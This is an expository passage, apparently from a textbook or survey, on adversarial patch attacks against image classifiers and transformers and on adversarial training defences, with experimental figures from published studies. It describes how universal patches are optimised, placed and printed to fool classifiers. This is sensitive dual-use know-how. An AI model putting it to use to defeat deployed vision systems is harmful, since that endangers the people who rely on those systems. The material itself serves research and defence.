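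The sum in step 5 makes the patch work in more than one scene. Suppose raising one value in the patch changes the target's log-probability at rates of +0.9, −0.4, −0.5 and −0.3 in four sampled scenes. An attacker who trained on the first scene alone would raise the value, but the average rate is −0.075, so an attacker who wants a universal patch lowers it. Over thousands of rounds, patterns that depend on one background or exact position cancel out, leaving those that help in most scenes.

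Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on changes to whole images before anyone applied it to patches. They altered each of 1,000 ImageNet images so that it would be classified as a randomly chosen target class. They then applied 1,000 random combinations of resizing, rotation, shifting, brightness change and noise to each altered image. On average, Inception v3 classified 96.4% of an image's transformed versions as the target class. Adversarial examples made with standard methods often stop working after minor transformations.

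Making a patch takes a lot of computation, but the attacker does it only once per patch. Pintor and colleagues used 20 training images, three classifiers and 5,000 rounds for each patch, or 300,000 forward and backward passes. The finished patch can then be used on new images without further computation, and other people can download and print it.

### The toaster experiment

Brown and colleagues chose "toaster" as the target class and compared several ways of making the patch. In the white-box ensemble attack, they trained one patch on five ImageNet classifiers (Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19) and measured its average success on the same five. In a second white-box attack, they trained and tested the patch on a single model. For the black-box test, they trained a patch on four of the models and tested it on the fifth. As a control, they used an ordinary picture of a toaster.

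Each patch was tested at a range of sizes, pasted at random locations on 400 random test images per size. A picture of a real toaster, used as a control, was much less successful than the computed patches. This control matters because a scene with a toaster pasted into it does contain a toaster, so a classifier limited to one label could reasonably choose "toaster". The computed patches therefore succeed by doing more than adding a second object to the scene.

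The patch's main drawback was its size. According to Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, the white-box patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of the tests. On a 224 by 224 image, that is a square about 71 pixels wide. Brown and colleagues note that a patch for unknown models, arbitrary scenes and a chosen label has to be much larger than one that only needs to cause some error on one known image. They also disguised the patch by keeping its colours close to a tie-dye pattern and shaping it like a peace sign. According to Karmon and colleagues, the disguised patch had to cover about 35% of the image for a similar success rate.

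For the physical test, Brown and colleagues printed the ensemble patch as a sticker on a standard colour printer. VGG16 classified a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker next to the banana, the classification changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. VGG16 was one of the five models used to make the patch, so this was a white-box attack. Brown and colleagues also tried the sticker in other real scenes but give no success rate for the printed version.

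They also tested the printed patch on Demitasse, a third-party phone application. The patch transferred only in part, and only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. They suggest the result may have been weaker because they had not optimised the colours for printing.

### Patches for one image

An attacker who already has the image can use a much smaller patch. Karmon and colleagues used squares of 42 by 42 pixels, which covered 2% of each 299 by 299 image, and placed them near the corners, where they were unlikely to hide the main object. They optimised each patch on Inception v3 for one image and one location. The loss was designed to raise the score of the target class and lower the score of whichever class currently led.

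In most of these tests, the patch could take values outside the range from 0 to 1, which no printer or camera can produce. The network gave the target class at least 90% confidence in 75% or 79% of cases (the paper gives both figures). It ranked the target first in 91% of cases and made some error in 98%.

When Karmon and colleagues shifted one of these patches by a single pixel, the network again predicted the original class with high confidence. A patch moved to another image also failed to fool the network, unless they copied a border of the surrounding picture along with it.

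Karmon and colleagues then made a universal version by drawing a random patch location and one of 100 training images at each step, much as Brown and colleagues do. They tested it on 100 new images, with the patch in the bottom right corner. When the patch's pixel values were unrestricted, the network chose the target class in 89% of attempts and misclassified the image in all of them. When the patch was limited to values that a real image can hold, the rates fell to 74.1% and 78.9%. A universal patch can therefore work while covering only 2% of the pixels, but they made theirs for one known network and did not try to print it.

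Patches work better for some target classes than for others. Those targeting "baseball" succeeded on more than 90% of the images from most source classes, while those targeting "volcano" usually succeeded on fewer than 20%. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small patch can imitate a local texture more easily than the overall shape of a mountain.

### Searching for the worst location

The attacker can also optimise where the patch goes. In each round of the attack in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020), the attacker first changes every value in the patch along the sign of the gradient. The attacker then tries shifting the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and keeps the shift that raises the loss most, if any of them raises it. This search adds four forward passes to each round.

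Rao and colleagues attacked small networks with patches of 8 by 8 pixels on images of 32 by 32 pixels, covering 6.25% of the area. They kept the patch out of the central 10 by 10 pixels so that it could not hide the object. The patch's location made a large difference on German traffic signs but almost none on CIFAR-10, where an ordinarily trained network misclassified at least 99.9% of images wherever the patch went.

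| Location of the patch | Traffic signs misclassified |
|---|---|
| No patch | 2.7% |
| Fixed, near the top left corner | 12.5% |
| Random | 95.4% |
| Random start, then search in all four directions | 98.8% |

The 95.4% overstates the effect of a single random placement, because Rao and colleagues ran each attack from 33 starting points and counted an image as broken if any run succeeded. The "random" attacker therefore tried up to 33 locations per image. The step-by-step search raised the figure by only 3.4 points. A tester who fixes the patch in one corner could still conclude that an undefended network is fairly safe.

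Other attackers keep the pattern fixed and search only for a location. In *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, Wei, Ruan and colleagues (2023) pasted a fixed sticker at every point of a grid on 100 photographs of faces and recorded where it fooled each of several face classifiers. The effective locations clustered in a few regions, which partly overlapped between classifiers. An attacker can therefore find these regions on a substitute model and then needs only a few queries to the target model.

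In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) moved ready-made patches from the ImageNet-Patch collection across ImageNet images in steps of two pixels. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels with the target "plate", placed at random, fooled ResNet-50 on 39% of the images the model had classified correctly. At least one location worked for 84% of the images, and for 69% even when they shrank the patch to 10 by 10 pixels, 0.2% of the image.

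The last figure is hard to interpret because Kimhi and colleagues did not repeat the sweep with random patterns. A sweep allows thousands of attempts on each image, and even a plain grey square might cause errors on images that the network had only just classified correctly. They also tested a placement rule that needs no access to the classifier, in which a separate network finds the main object and the large patch is put on top of it. This raised the success rate by 6 or 7 points over random placement on each of four ordinarily trained models. Some of that gain may come from hiding the object, which Rao and colleagues had ruled out.

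### How a small region outweighs the rest

A patch that covers 5% of an image can override the evidence for the correct class in the other 95%. Brown and colleagues attribute this to how classifiers are trained on ImageNet. A photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so the network has to learn to detect the most salient one. They argue that the patch is far more salient to the network than any real object.

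To test this idea, Karmon and colleagues took images that a patch had caused the network to misclassify and used gradients to change all the pixels, step by step, until the network gave the original label again. If the patch dominated the network's decision, most of the changes should have fallen inside it. In several examples at least as much change fell outside, and in a few the patch barely changed. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) treats the salience account as refuted.

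That seems too strong. The gradient points to the smallest change that would restore the old label, and that change need not involve whatever caused the error. If someone shouts over a conversation, the others can be heard again by speaking up, even though the shouting drowned them out. The experiment does show that gradients are an unreliable way to locate a patch.

The structure of convolutional networks suggests how a small patch can outweigh the rest of an image. Many of these networks end by averaging evidence over a grid of positions, and the usual layers put no upper limit on the evidence from any one position. In a 7 by 7 grid, for example, the correct class might lead by 2 at 45 of the 49 positions, for a total lead of 90. An attacker who controls the other four positions can still make the wrong class win by giving it a lead of more than 22.5 at each.

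*PatchGuard* (2020) describes this behaviour in networks where each position depends on only a small part of the image. A patch can reach only a few positions in such a network, so the attacker has to create a small region of abnormally high values, which the paper's proposed defence looks for and masks. In an ordinary deep network, each position depends on a much larger part of the image, so a patch can influence more positions and may not need such extreme values at any of them. A later section on normalisation layers discusses limiting the size of internal activations as a defence.

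Vision transformers have a different weak point. Each tile of the image gathers information from all the others through attention, a weighted average whose weights add up to 1. To set the weights, the network computes a "query" for the gathering tile and a "key" for every tile it gathers from. A tile's weight grows exponentially with how well its key matches the query. If 196 tiles match equally well, each gets a weight of 0.5%. If one tile's match score exceeds the others by 10, its weight rises to 99%.

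*Give Me Your Attention* (2022) presents attacks that exploit this. The attacker optimises the patch so that the queries of all tiles match the key of a tile under the patch. That tile then supplies most of the information the network gathers. Patches covering 0.5% of the image, about the size of one of its 196 tiles, reduced the accuracy of some vision transformers on ImageNet to 0%.

*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) supports the attention account with an intervention. Smoothing the attention weights, so that no tile could attract nearly all the attention, made transformers more robust to patches and rarely lowered their clean accuracy. In the paper's experiments, a patch that exactly covered one tile still worked when moved to cover another, but shifting it a single pixel out of line with the tiles destroyed the effect. An attacker with a printed sticker cannot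 align it with the tiles, so they would have to include such shifts in the EOT average. The patches also hardly transferred to other images or models.

### What printing, viewing angle and lighting take away

The printer, the scene and the camera each change a physical patch before it reaches the classifier. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, a survey of 94 physical attacks, Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) name spatial distortion, changes in lighting and the limits of cameras as the main reasons researchers have studied digital attacks more.

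Athalye and colleagues measured the combined effect on two 3D-printed objects. They coloured the whole surface of each object instead of adding a patch, but the colours are distorted in the same ways as a patch's. During optimisation, they varied the brightness by a factor of 0.5 to 2, scaled each colour channel by 0.7 to 1.3, added camera noise and turned the object to any angle. They then photographed each object 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier always labelled prints with ordinary colours correctly.

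| Printed object | Target class | Classified as the target | Another wrong class | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The baseball failed to produce its target label in 41 photographs, but the classifier was still wrong in 31 of those, often giving a related answer such as "coffee". A low targeted success rate is therefore not reassuring for a defender who cares about any error.

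Printing changes a patch's colours. Athalye and colleagues found large colour errors even with a state-of-the-art 3D printer, and overcame them by including random colour shifts in the EOT average. Other attackers penalise colours that a printer cannot reproduce, or abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which a camera tends to blur.

EOT does not guarantee that a patch will work at angles outside the range used in training. Brown and colleagues advise readers who print their toaster sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright. Pintor and colleagues, who copied that set-up, trained with rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, so the advice roughly matches the range the patch was optimised for. An attacker can train on a wider range, but Athalye and colleagues found that this generally requires a larger change to the image.

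Distance makes the attack harder because a sticker farther from the camera fills less of the picture. A sticker that fills 10% of the picture at one metre fills 2.5% at two metres and about 1% at three. Given the sizes that Brown and colleagues needed, a universal sticker is a threat mainly when it is large or close to the camera.

### Ready-made patches on other models

Making a patch takes a lot of computation, so Pintor and colleagues published ten ready-made patches as a benchmark. Each is 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of a 224 by 224 image, and has its own target class, such as "banana" or "electric guitar". They made the patches on three older convolutional networks, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, and pasted each one onto 5,000 test images at random positions and angles. They then ran these 50,000 images through 127 models, eight of which are in the table.

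| Model | Used to make the patches | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patch | Target class reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Yes | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| SqueezeNet | Yes | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| GoogLeNet | No | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | No | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| Inception v3 | No | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| ResNet-50 adversarially trained against noise (Salman) | No | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |
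| Model trained on much more data (Yalniz) | No | 83.8% | 77.4% | 0.8% |

The patches still caused many errors in models that were not used to make them, but seldom made those models predict the target class. They did raise its ranking. GoogLeNet ranked it first for 9.0% of the images and among its top five for 32.6%. Three networks adversarially trained against noise almost never predicted the target class and lost 13 to 16 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 20 to 28 for the three ordinarily trained networks outside the original set.

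Any opaque square hides part of the picture, so some of these errors have nothing to do with the pattern. Pintor and colleagues therefore repeated the test with randomly generated patches. A model's accuracy with the random patches was close to a linear function of its clean accuracy. The optimised patches lowered accuracy more, and the drop was harder to predict from clean accuracy.

In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested the same ten patches on ten classifiers, including two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny. They also added impulse noise, which sets randomly chosen pixels to extreme values. Their test images came from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, so the accuracies are not directly comparable with those above.

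| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patch | Accuracy with patch and impulse noise | Target class reported, patch alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 46.5% | 2.7% | 11.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7% | 60.9% | 12.5% | 7.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 82.7% | 62.8% | 0.7% |
| Swin-Tiny | 85.7% | 83.7% | 66.1% | 0.7% |

Kumar and Agarwal conclude that patches are more dangerous in noisy conditions. Their accuracy figures do not establish this, because they report none for noise alone, which might account for much of the drop in accuracy. Their target-class figures are better evidence, since there is no reason to expect random noise to favour "banana". On ResNet-50, the patches produced their target class 7.0% of the time without added noise and 30.3% of the time with impulse noise.

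The two transformers lost barely two points to the patches alone, which Kumar and Agarwal interpret as greater robustness. But the patches had been optimised against three convolutional networks, not against a transformer. *Give Me Your Attention* reduced vision transformers to 0% accuracy with patches a tenth of that size by attacking the attention mechanism. Ready-made patches can quickly expose a weak model, but a model that withstands them has only withstood a transfer attack. They are also a poor test of object detectors, which examine many regions of an image separately. Sharma and colleagues report that patches made for classifiers usually fail to fool these detectors.

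## Adversarial training against noise

In adversarial training, the trainer attacks the network as it learns and adjusts its weights so that it labels each altered image correctly. Early versions used FGSM. Mądry and colleagues switched to PGD and wrote the training goal as an optimisation problem, a formulation that later work has largely kept.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues instead minimise the average of the highest loss an attacker can cause on each image:

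min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over images x with labels y, and S is the set of changes the budget allows. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from the earlier section on noise, and the outer minimum is the trainer's problem.

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact solution. The margin is the score in favour of the correct class, and it is positive when the classifier is right. As with the simplified classifier in the section on noise, an attacker with an L-infinity budget of ε can lower the margin by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training is therefore ordinary training with this maximum subtracted from every margin.

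This subtraction changes which pixels are worth using. If a pixel value shifts by an average of μ towards the correct class, a weight of size m on it adds mμ to the average margin, and the noise subtracts mε. The weight therefore increases the margin overall only if μ is greater than ε. Ordinary training can combine thousands of pixels with small shifts, but adversarial training drives the weights on those with the smallest shifts towards zero.

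A deep network has no such formula, so the trainer approximates the inner maximum with PGD. The outer problem is complicated because the worst change, δ, depends on the weights, which training updates. Danskin's theorem shows that the trainer can ignore this dependence if the loss is smooth and δ is the worst change. The trainer can then hold δ fixed, compute the gradient at x + δ as usual, and obtain a direction that lowers the worst-case loss.

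Neither condition holds exactly, because common network layers are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues therefore rely on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial images fell steadily during training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

They also argue that a very small value of the objective would guarantee that no allowed attack succeeds. This is true of the exact objective, but PGD only gives a lower bound on the inner maximum, and training only covers the training images, so adversarial training does not certify robustness on a new image.

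### The training loop and its cost

The procedure for an L-infinity budget is as follows.

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random starting point within the budget.
3. Run k steps of PGD against the current weights.
4. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
5. Hold the altered images fixed and update the weights to reduce that loss.
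6. Discard the altered images and repeat with the next batch.

The attack has to run again for every batch because each update changes the network's weights, and noise that fooled the network before the update may not fool it afterwards. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 attack steps of size 2/255, with the total noise limited to 8/255. They saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times per image, since each image gets a new random start the next time it is used in training.

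An ordinary update takes one forward and one backward pass, while an update with k attack steps takes k + 1 of each. Ten attack steps multiply the computation by less than 11, because the attack's backward passes compute gradients only for the image, which takes less arithmetic than computing them for the weights. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) counts a backward pass as about two forward passes of arithmetic when it computes gradients for the weights, and about one when it computes them only for the image.

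An ordinary update therefore takes 3 units of computation and each attack step takes 2, so an adversarial update with k attack steps takes 2k + 3. This is 1.7 times the computation of an ordinary update for one attack step, 5.7 times for 7 and 7.7 times for 10. If the program also computes the unused weight gradients during the attack, the factor rises to k + 1.

Adversarial training takes little compute for a small network. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports that training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10 attack steps per batch took about 6 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their largest network on images of the same size.

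### TRADES: separating accuracy from stability

A network can fail on an attacked image because it would have misclassified the image anyway, or because the attack pushed a correctly classified image across a class boundary. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) built a training loss called TRADES on this distinction, with one term for each kind of failure:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

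The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the class probabilities for the altered image differ from those for the clean one. The constant β sets the weight of that difference.

An example with one image, two classes and two possible networks shows what β does. Both networks give the correct class a probability of 0.6 under the worst attack, but network A gives it 0.9 without an attack and network B 0.7.

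| Loss | Network A (0.9 clean, 0.6 attacked) | Network B (0.7 clean, 0.6 attacked) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain min-max loss | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| TRADES, β = 5 | 1.24 | 0.46 |

The plain loss does not depend on the clean image, so it is the same for both. With β = 1, TRADES favours A, which is more confident about the clean image. With β = 5, it strongly favours B, whose answer changes less under attack.

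TRADES's large lead in robust accuracy over Mądry and colleagues' network may not be due to its objective alone, because the two teams' training also differed in other respects. In late 2020, RobustBench listed Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, and the TRADES network, with the same architecture, at 84.92% and 53.08%. On the same list, a network trained with the plain objective, but stopped before its robustness declined, had 85.34% and 53.42%, although it was also larger.

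Amini and colleagues trained the same ResNet-18 with each objective. The plain objective gave 84.59% clean and 49.12% robust accuracy, and TRADES gave 83.01% and 47.03%. They report a β of only 0.6, where Bartoldson and colleagues used 5, so this may not be a fair test of TRADES either. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review combined with a testing tool, cites work by Li and colleagues showing that some TRADES settings lead to gradient masking. The choice of objective probably matters less than the choice of data and when training stops.

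### Budget, steps, network and data

The training budget should match the threat model, but some budgets are too large for any defence. If an attacker may change each pixel value by 0.5, they can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues use this argument to dismiss an earlier claim of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which was based only on FGSM attacks.

The number of attack steps needed depends on the budget. FGSM is enough for small budgets, where it finds almost the same examples as PGD with far less computation. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM training gave no robustness to PGD. Bartoldson and colleagues report that ten steps have since become common practice on that dataset.

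Adversarial training also needs a larger network. The boundary between two classes has to avoid a box of altered images around each training image, so it has to bend more than a boundary that only separates the original images. Mądry and colleagues trained a series of MNIST networks, doubling the size each time. The smallest networks could learn to classify digits in ordinary training, but they gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

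More training data also helps. On the late-2020 leaderboard, one large architecture, WideResNet-70-16, reached 85.29% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy without extra training images, and 91.10% and 65.87% with them.

Real images in the right classes are scarce, so later teams generated them. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much this helps by training eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images each. They repeated this with several image generators of different quality. They then fitted the resulting loss with a formula of the type that researchers use for language models:

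loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and E the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Higher-quality generated images lower E. When the images are good, the fitted formula implies that N and D should be increased at about the same rate.

The previous leader on CIFAR-10 had not followed that recipe. It had 267 million weights, too many for the amount of data, and reached a robust accuracy of 70.69%. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of training computation but more images, and reached 71.59% with only 79 million weights. The formula also predicts that halving the best network size takes about 10% more training computation, which is useful to a defender who runs the network many times a day.

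Generated images can replace real ones. A network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained only on generated images reached 93.27% clean and 71.7% robust accuracy. Their best network used 500 million training samples, with one real image for every seven generated ones.

### How robust the best networks are

Adversarial training earned its reputation because its results held up when other researchers retested them. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 0.031, just below 8/255, and it kept an accuracy of 47%. Later, even AutoAttack lowered the originally reported accuracy of 45.8% by less than two points. Most defences from that period lost far more accuracy under stronger attacks.

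Adversarial training has improved substantially since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) reviewed all 186 adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard. The top entries in the leaderboard's four categories all use a post-training step called MeanSparse, and the table compares each with the same network without that step. Robust accuracy means accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
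|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| | with MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| | with MeanSparse | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| | with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | Swin-L, a transformer | 78.92% | 59.56% |
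| | with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% |

CIFAR-100 has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, so stronger ones may exist elsewhere.

The lower figure in each pair is the safer estimate of what adversarial training achieves. Amini and colleagues add MeanSparse to an already trained network. Just before each activation function, it replaces every value close to its channel's average with that average. They argue that small variations near the average carry little information about the class, but that an attacker can exploit them. The replacement also sets the gradient to zero wherever it applies, and they acknowledge that this masks gradients.

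To check that the gain was real, they designed an adaptive attack and tried it on a modified ResNet-18. It reduced accuracy to 53.56%, compared with 51.56% for the unmodified network under ordinary PGD. This doesn't settle whether the gain was real, because the adaptive attack was weaker than standard APGD, which they had already run and which reduced the same modified network to 50.37%. They also ran Square Attack, which needs no gradients, and again the modified network did better than the original. Part of the gain may well be real, but the leading networks have not been tested against a strong attack designed around this step.

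Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 may also be limited to well below 100%. In the formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted, it levels off near 90%, even with unlimited generated images of perfect quality. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 current graphics processors.

To test whether people could do better, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of the team and GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network had got wrong. If the human labellers would have classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like an object of another class. Leaving those out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71%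 to 79.49%.

Three colleagues are a small sample, the images were tiny, and the assumption about the remaining images favours the humans. But the result weakens the usual justification for the 8/255 budget, which is that no permitted change alters what the picture shows. The attacks came from a robust network, and other researchers have found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. Some of the remaining errors on the leaderboard are therefore not really errors, although most are.

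### Robust overfitting

Training for too long usually does little harm in ordinary training, but it does more in adversarial training. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports that robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising, while robust accuracy on the test images peaks and then declines. The peak often comes soon after the trainer first reduces the learning rate, which controls the size of the weight updates. Clean test accuracy may keep improving, so a trainer who watches only clean accuracy will not notice the decline.

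Even the best networks are much more robust on training images than on test images. Amini and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network from near the top of the leaderboard with APGD, using cross-entropy loss. Its robust accuracy was 93.44% on the training images and 73.87% on the test images, a gap of almost 20 points. Its clean accuracy was 99.15% on the training images and 93.27% on the test images, a gap of about 6 points.

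The simplest remedy is to measure robust accuracy after every pass through the training data and keep the version of the model that scores highest. Amini and colleagues did this for their ResNet-18, which they trained for 200 passes, reducing the learning rate after 100 and 150. They chose the version by its accuracy on the test images, which slightly inflates the final result, and using a separate validation set would avoid this.

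Generated images keep a network from memorising its training data if it sees each image only once. In the runs that Bartoldson and colleagues used to fit their formula, almost every image was new to the network.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with FGSM takes only 1.7 times as much computation as ordinary training, but it can fail suddenly, within a single pass through the data. Accuracy on FGSM images jumps, sometimes above accuracy on clean images, while accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero. Someone who tests robustness only with FGSM will therefore think the training has succeeded.

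The cause is step 3 of the training loop, where FGSM tests only one altered version of each image, at the far edge of the budget. Suppose the margin along the direction of the attack is 1.0 at the original image, −0.5 after a change of 4/255 and 0.5 after a change of 8/255. FGSM tests only the change of 8/255, where the classifier is right and the loss is low, so training does not correct the error at 4/255. PGD with steps of 2/255 reaches that error in two steps. Training on FGSM images can bend the loss surface into this shape, because doing so lowers the training loss more easily than making the network robust.

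A network trained on FGSM images can also learn to recognise the label from the pattern of the noise, because the attack uses the correct label to compute the change and always changes a given image in the same way. This effect, called label leaking, explains how accuracy on attacked images can exceed accuracy on clean ones. Mądry and colleagues observed it at large budgets, and the affected networks did badly both on clean images and under PGD.

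One-step training can still work with precautions. In *Fast Is Better Than Free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter start each FGSM step from a random point within the budget. They also run PGD on a small batch periodically and stop training if accuracy on that batch collapses. Their ResNet-18 appeared on the late-2020 RobustBench list with 83.34% clean and 43.21% robust accuracy, close to the 44.04% robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' much larger network, which needed 7 attack steps per batch. The PGD test takes little compute and is worth running whatever attack is used in training.

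### Budgets and norms outside the training

Adversarial training protects a model best against the kinds of changes used in training. Amini and colleagues tested two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one trained normally and one adversarially trained at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They attacked both networks at a range of L-infinity budgets, using APGD with both cross-entropy and DLR losses.

| Attack budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training at 8/255 |
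|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.36% | 84.59% |
| 1/255 | 49.09% | 81.10% |
| 2/255 | 4.86% | 77.72% |
| 4/255 | 0.0% | 68.88% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 49.12% |
| 12/255 | not tested | 28.12% |
| 16/255 | not tested | 11.97% |

Robustness declines steadily as attacks exceed the training budget, and little remains at twice that budget. The decline is more abrupt on MNIST, where Mądry and colleagues trained their network with a budget of 0.3 and found that accuracy dropped sharply just beyond it. A defender who underestimates the attacker's budget may therefore get much less protection than the accuracy reported at the training budget suggests.

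Adversarial training against one norm gives only partial protection against attacks in another. Under an L2 attack with a budget of about 0.5, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 in the table had an accuracy of 59.98%. On the late-2020 leaderboard, a ResNet-18 trained against L2 attacks had an accuracy of 67.68% for nearly the same budget, and a clean accuracy of 88.67%. The two networks differ in other details, so the 8-point gap is only a rough measure of how much training against a different norm lowers accuracy.

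An L2 budget of 0.5 is also a mild test for a network trained at 8/255, since a change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of 1.74. The network has not trained on larger changes concentrated on fewer values. Attacks that may change a handful of pixels by any amount are a much more extreme case, and researchers are still finding stronger ones. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested such an attack on four robust ImageNet models. It succeeded on 90 images that the existing combination of attacks had missed, and failed on 60 that the combination had broken. Any robustness figure for this kind of change is likely to fall further. Training against patches, where the free pixels sit together, requires a separate attack.

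### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually compare a new network with earlier robust ones, so readers can easily miss how much clean accuracy is lost relative to ordinary training. Bunzel compared each leaderboard model with an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 3.5 on CIFAR-10 with the L2 budget, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

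These averages include many old models, and newer robust models lose less clean accuracy. The mean clean accuracy of the robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. On CIFAR-10, the best network without MeanSparse reaches 93.68%, only about two points below the 95% to 96% that Bunzel lists for ordinary WideResNets. However, those ordinary networks did not have hundreds of millions of generated images to learn from. The ImageNet comparisons also use older training recipes for the ordinary networks, so the true loss of accuracy is probably somewhat larger.

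Whether adversarial training is worth using depends on how often attacks occur. Of the two ResNet-18 networks above, the adversarially trained one is 9.8 points less accurate on clean images and 49.1 points more accurate on images attacked at 8/255. Its overall accuracy is therefore higher only if more than about 17% of the images are attacked. Few systems face attacks that often, so the usual argument for adversarial training is that errors under attack do far more harm than ordinary ones.

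Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that it can be, and prove it for a simple artificial dataset. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time. It also has d weak features, each equal to a small number η times the label, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

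If η is 3/√d, a classifier that averages the weak features is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift each feature by 2η can give the weak features of one class the same distribution as those of the other, and the classifier is then almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, provided the shift is too small to flip that feature. In this example, the robust classifier is about 5 points less accurate on clean data than the one that averages the weak features.

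No classifier can avoid this problem. After the attack, an example labelled +1 usually has a strong feature of +1 and weak features typical of −1. The 5% of unattacked examples labelled −1 whose strong feature is misleading look exactly the same. A classifier must give the same answer to both, so it can only gain robustness by getting these unusual clean examples wrong. Tsipras and colleagues show that if clean accuracy is 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, even with more data or a larger network.

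The proof applies to photographs only if they resemble this dataset, and mostly they don't seem to. People classify clean photographs well and are rarely confused by faint noise, which suggests that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. The invalid images found by Bartoldson and colleagues are the exception. If a change of 8/255 can turn a picture of a horse into a convincing picture of a deer, a network that still labels the picture a horse will be wrong about a real deer that looks the same. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) accordingly attributes part of the conflict to the definition of robustness.

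Others attribute the loss of clean accuracy to too little data or too small a network. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues argued in 2018 that robust classification needs more training data than ordinary classification. The CIFAR-10 network with 99.15% clean and 93.44% robust accuracy on its training images supports their argument. It shows that one network can have both on tens of thousands of real photographs, though it does not do the same on new images. Extra data also raised clean and robust accuracy together in the WideResNet-70-16 comparison, so the network trained without it had not reached the limit of a fixed trade-off.

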